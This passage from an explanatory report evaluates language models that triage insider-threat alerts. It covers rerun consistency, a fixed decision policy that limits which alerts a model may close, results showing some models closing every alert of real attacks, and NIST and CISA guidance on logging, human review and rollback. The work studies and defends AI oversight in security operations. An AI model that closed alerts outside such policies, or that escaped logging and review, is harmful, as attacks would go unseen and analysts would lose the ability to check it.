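A test result applies to one version of a model with one prompt, and sometimes to only one run. When Canale reran Flash-lite, it repeated its verdicts exactly, including the mistakes. Gemini 4 was less consistent, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. It once kept an attack's only alert in the first run and closed it in the second. Running each test alert several times shows how often verdicts change.

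When a vendor changes the model, the customer should rerun the same tests before the new version closes anything. Canale built a similar test for the detectors, meant to run every night. A program generates a new simulated period and reports a failure if any main measure is more than three standard deviations worse than in ten reference periods. Canale tried one new period, and it passed. But such limits can be too loose. The reference recall for graph fusion was 0.76 ± 0.04, and if 0.04 is the standard deviation, recall could fall to 0.64 without a failure.

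Rerunning old cases also cannot show how a system handles new types of attack. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types only after tuning the detection rules on the other 16. The tuned rules found 85% of the attacks they were tuned on and 22% of attacks of the new types, while tuned graph fusion fell from 97% to 30%. A fair test therefore uses whole types of attack that were left out of tuning. For example, a company might tune its insider-threat system on theft by departing staff and test it on sabotage.

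General-purpose models aren't tuned to a company's past cases, but they have biases of their own. On 1,000 of CrowdStrike's test alerts, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 97% of the harmless ones but called more than half of the malicious ones harmless. The same model had achieved the best possible verdict score in OrgForge-IT. Neither result predicts how the model would do on another company's alerts, and both predate the current Claude models.

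### Canale's decision policy

A decision policy is a set of fixed rules outside the model that determine which alerts it may close on its own. Canale's complete pipeline works as follows:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its isolated container, go straight to analysts.
2. Graph fusion combines the remaining signals into alerts with a risk score. An alert with a risk of 0.9 or more goes to analysts without a model call.
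3. Gemini 4 judges the other alerts. It can close one only with a "benign" verdict and a stated confidence of at least 0.9.
4. Every alert it does not close goes to an analyst.

Canale ran this on three simulated two-day periods with 209 attacks, of which the detectors found 127. Analysts would see 102 of those whatever the model decided, and the other 25 depended on its decision. An attack counts as erased if the model closes all of its alerts.

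| Model in the pipeline | Attacks that reach analysts | False alarms a day | Attacks erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 17.8 | – |
| Gemini 4 | 61% | 5.8 | 0 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 60% | 11.1 | 1 of 25 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised, one epoch | 54% | 2.2 | 15 of 25 |
| Qwen3-4B, then reinforcement learning | 59% | 7.5 | 4 of 25 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised, two epochs | 61% | 10.2 | 0 of 25 |
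| Gemini 4, three new periods | 57% | 5.8 | 4 of 23 |

Gemini 4 erased none of the 25 attacks, but a model that erases 11% of such attacks would have a 5% chance of doing the same. On three new periods, which Canale generated after fixing the design, Gemini 4 erased 4 of 23, or 17%.

The policy mainly helps by limiting the damage a bad model can do. The worst Qwen model erased 15 of the 25 attacks it was allowed to decide, but the policy did not let it decide the other 102. The confidence rule did not restrain the Qwen models, whose stated confidence was always 0.9. It did help with Gemini 4, which erased 4 of the 127 detected attacks and left 3.3 false alarms a day when it had no restrictions. With the confidence and risk conditions, Gemini 4 erased no attacks and left 5.8 false alarms a day.

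That is about three extra false alarms for each attack saved, and the ratio is this low because the simulation is full of attacks. If a company had the same number of false alarms but only one detected insider case a month, the conditions would save one case about every 32 months and add about 2,400 false alarms in that time. That may be worthwhile if an analyst only takes a quick look at pseudonymous logs for each false alarm, but 2,400 investigations of colleagues would be very hard to justify.

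### What a policy cannot repair

Rules about which alerts a model may close don't help with attacks that never raise an alert. In the first three periods, the pipeline found 113 of 128 attacks of the types Canale had used for tuning (88%), but 14 of 81 attacks of other types (17%). Adding Gemini 4 changed neither number. A thief who used a method that the company's rules don't anticipate would probably get past the detectors.

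The protection also relies on attacks raising several alerts, which insider cases may not do. Gemini 4 closed 109 of the 395 alerts it received that contained attack evidence. Every attack remained visible only because each had at least one other alert that the model left open.

The policy was not designed to protect the innocent either. Every alert above the risk limit goes to an analyst, even when a ticket fully explains it, so Joan's case would go to one because of her high score, whatever the evidence in her favour. The model could still help by attaching the ticket to the alert, without the power to close it.

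A company would need to adapt these rules for insider alerts. It could let the model close an alert only if all required searches succeeded and the records contain an innocent explanation that the software has checked. It could also bar the model from closing kinds of alerts it was not trained on, a rule that Canale proposed but did not test. The model should not be able to lock an account. Under such a policy, Joan's alert would go to an analyst because her manager's permission was never written down, and the analyst could phone the manager.

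### What official guidance recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance that many companies use to organise their security. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, drafted NIST's advice on using AI for defence, and they list identifying insider threats among its uses. Several of their recommendations apply directly to triage:

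- People should review AI findings on suspicious events, and staff should flag misclassified incidents early.
- Logs should show what the system received, what it answered and whether the answer complied with policy. Companies should consider protecting these logs from tampering.
- New versions should pass prompt tests and adversarial tests, and a drop in safety or quality should block deployment.
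- Network changes or uses of privileged access that an AI system initiates should need human approval or pass a policy check.
- Companies should define in advance what triggers a return to an earlier version, and be able to disable the AI component.

Megas and colleagues also recommend sharing confidence scores with findings, which helps only if the scores are calibrated. In their entry on using AI to monitor staff activity, they mention benefits such as catching misuse of credentials, but their only advice on what to watch out for is that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The entry contains little about false accusations.

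The document is a preliminary draft from December 2025. NIST is still reviewing it after public comments, according to *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's page under its new name (SI stands for "super intelligence"). In May 2026, NIST (2026) was considering how to cover AI agents more prominently, including insecure access to tools, misuse of privileges and the difficulty of human oversight. Companies can't yet rely on NIST's incident-response guide for this either, because the current edition doesn't assume that defenders use AI, according to NIST's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*.

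CISA and its partners have published related advice, though not specifically on insider triage. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which CISA issued with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends strict access controls, logs of inputs and outputs, and a full evaluation before switching to a new model version. In 2025, CISA and Australia's cyber agency advised companies to make sure automated responses do not act against normal activity, which is a good argument against automatic lockouts.

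Access controls are especially important for a triage agent because it may be able to read the messages and files of every employee it monitors, and anyone who takes control of it would get the same access. Microsoft's agent runs under the sign-in of the person who last saved its configuration, which makes it harder to tell the agent's actions from that person's. A separate account with read-only access to the sources it needs would be safer. A log of the agent's searches would let the company check whether someone was using it to spy on a colleague.

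The logs need to record the model version, the prompt and the searches behind each verdict. If the company discovers that a version was closing real cases, it can then find and reopen every alert that version closed. The company may be unable to return to an earlier version if the vendor has retired it, so it also needs enough analysts to triage alerts without the model. Three analysts can handle 72 of the insider team's 80 daily alerts by hand. If the company cuts the team to one because the model does most of the triage, that analyst can handle 24, and every day without the model adds 56 alerts to the backlog.
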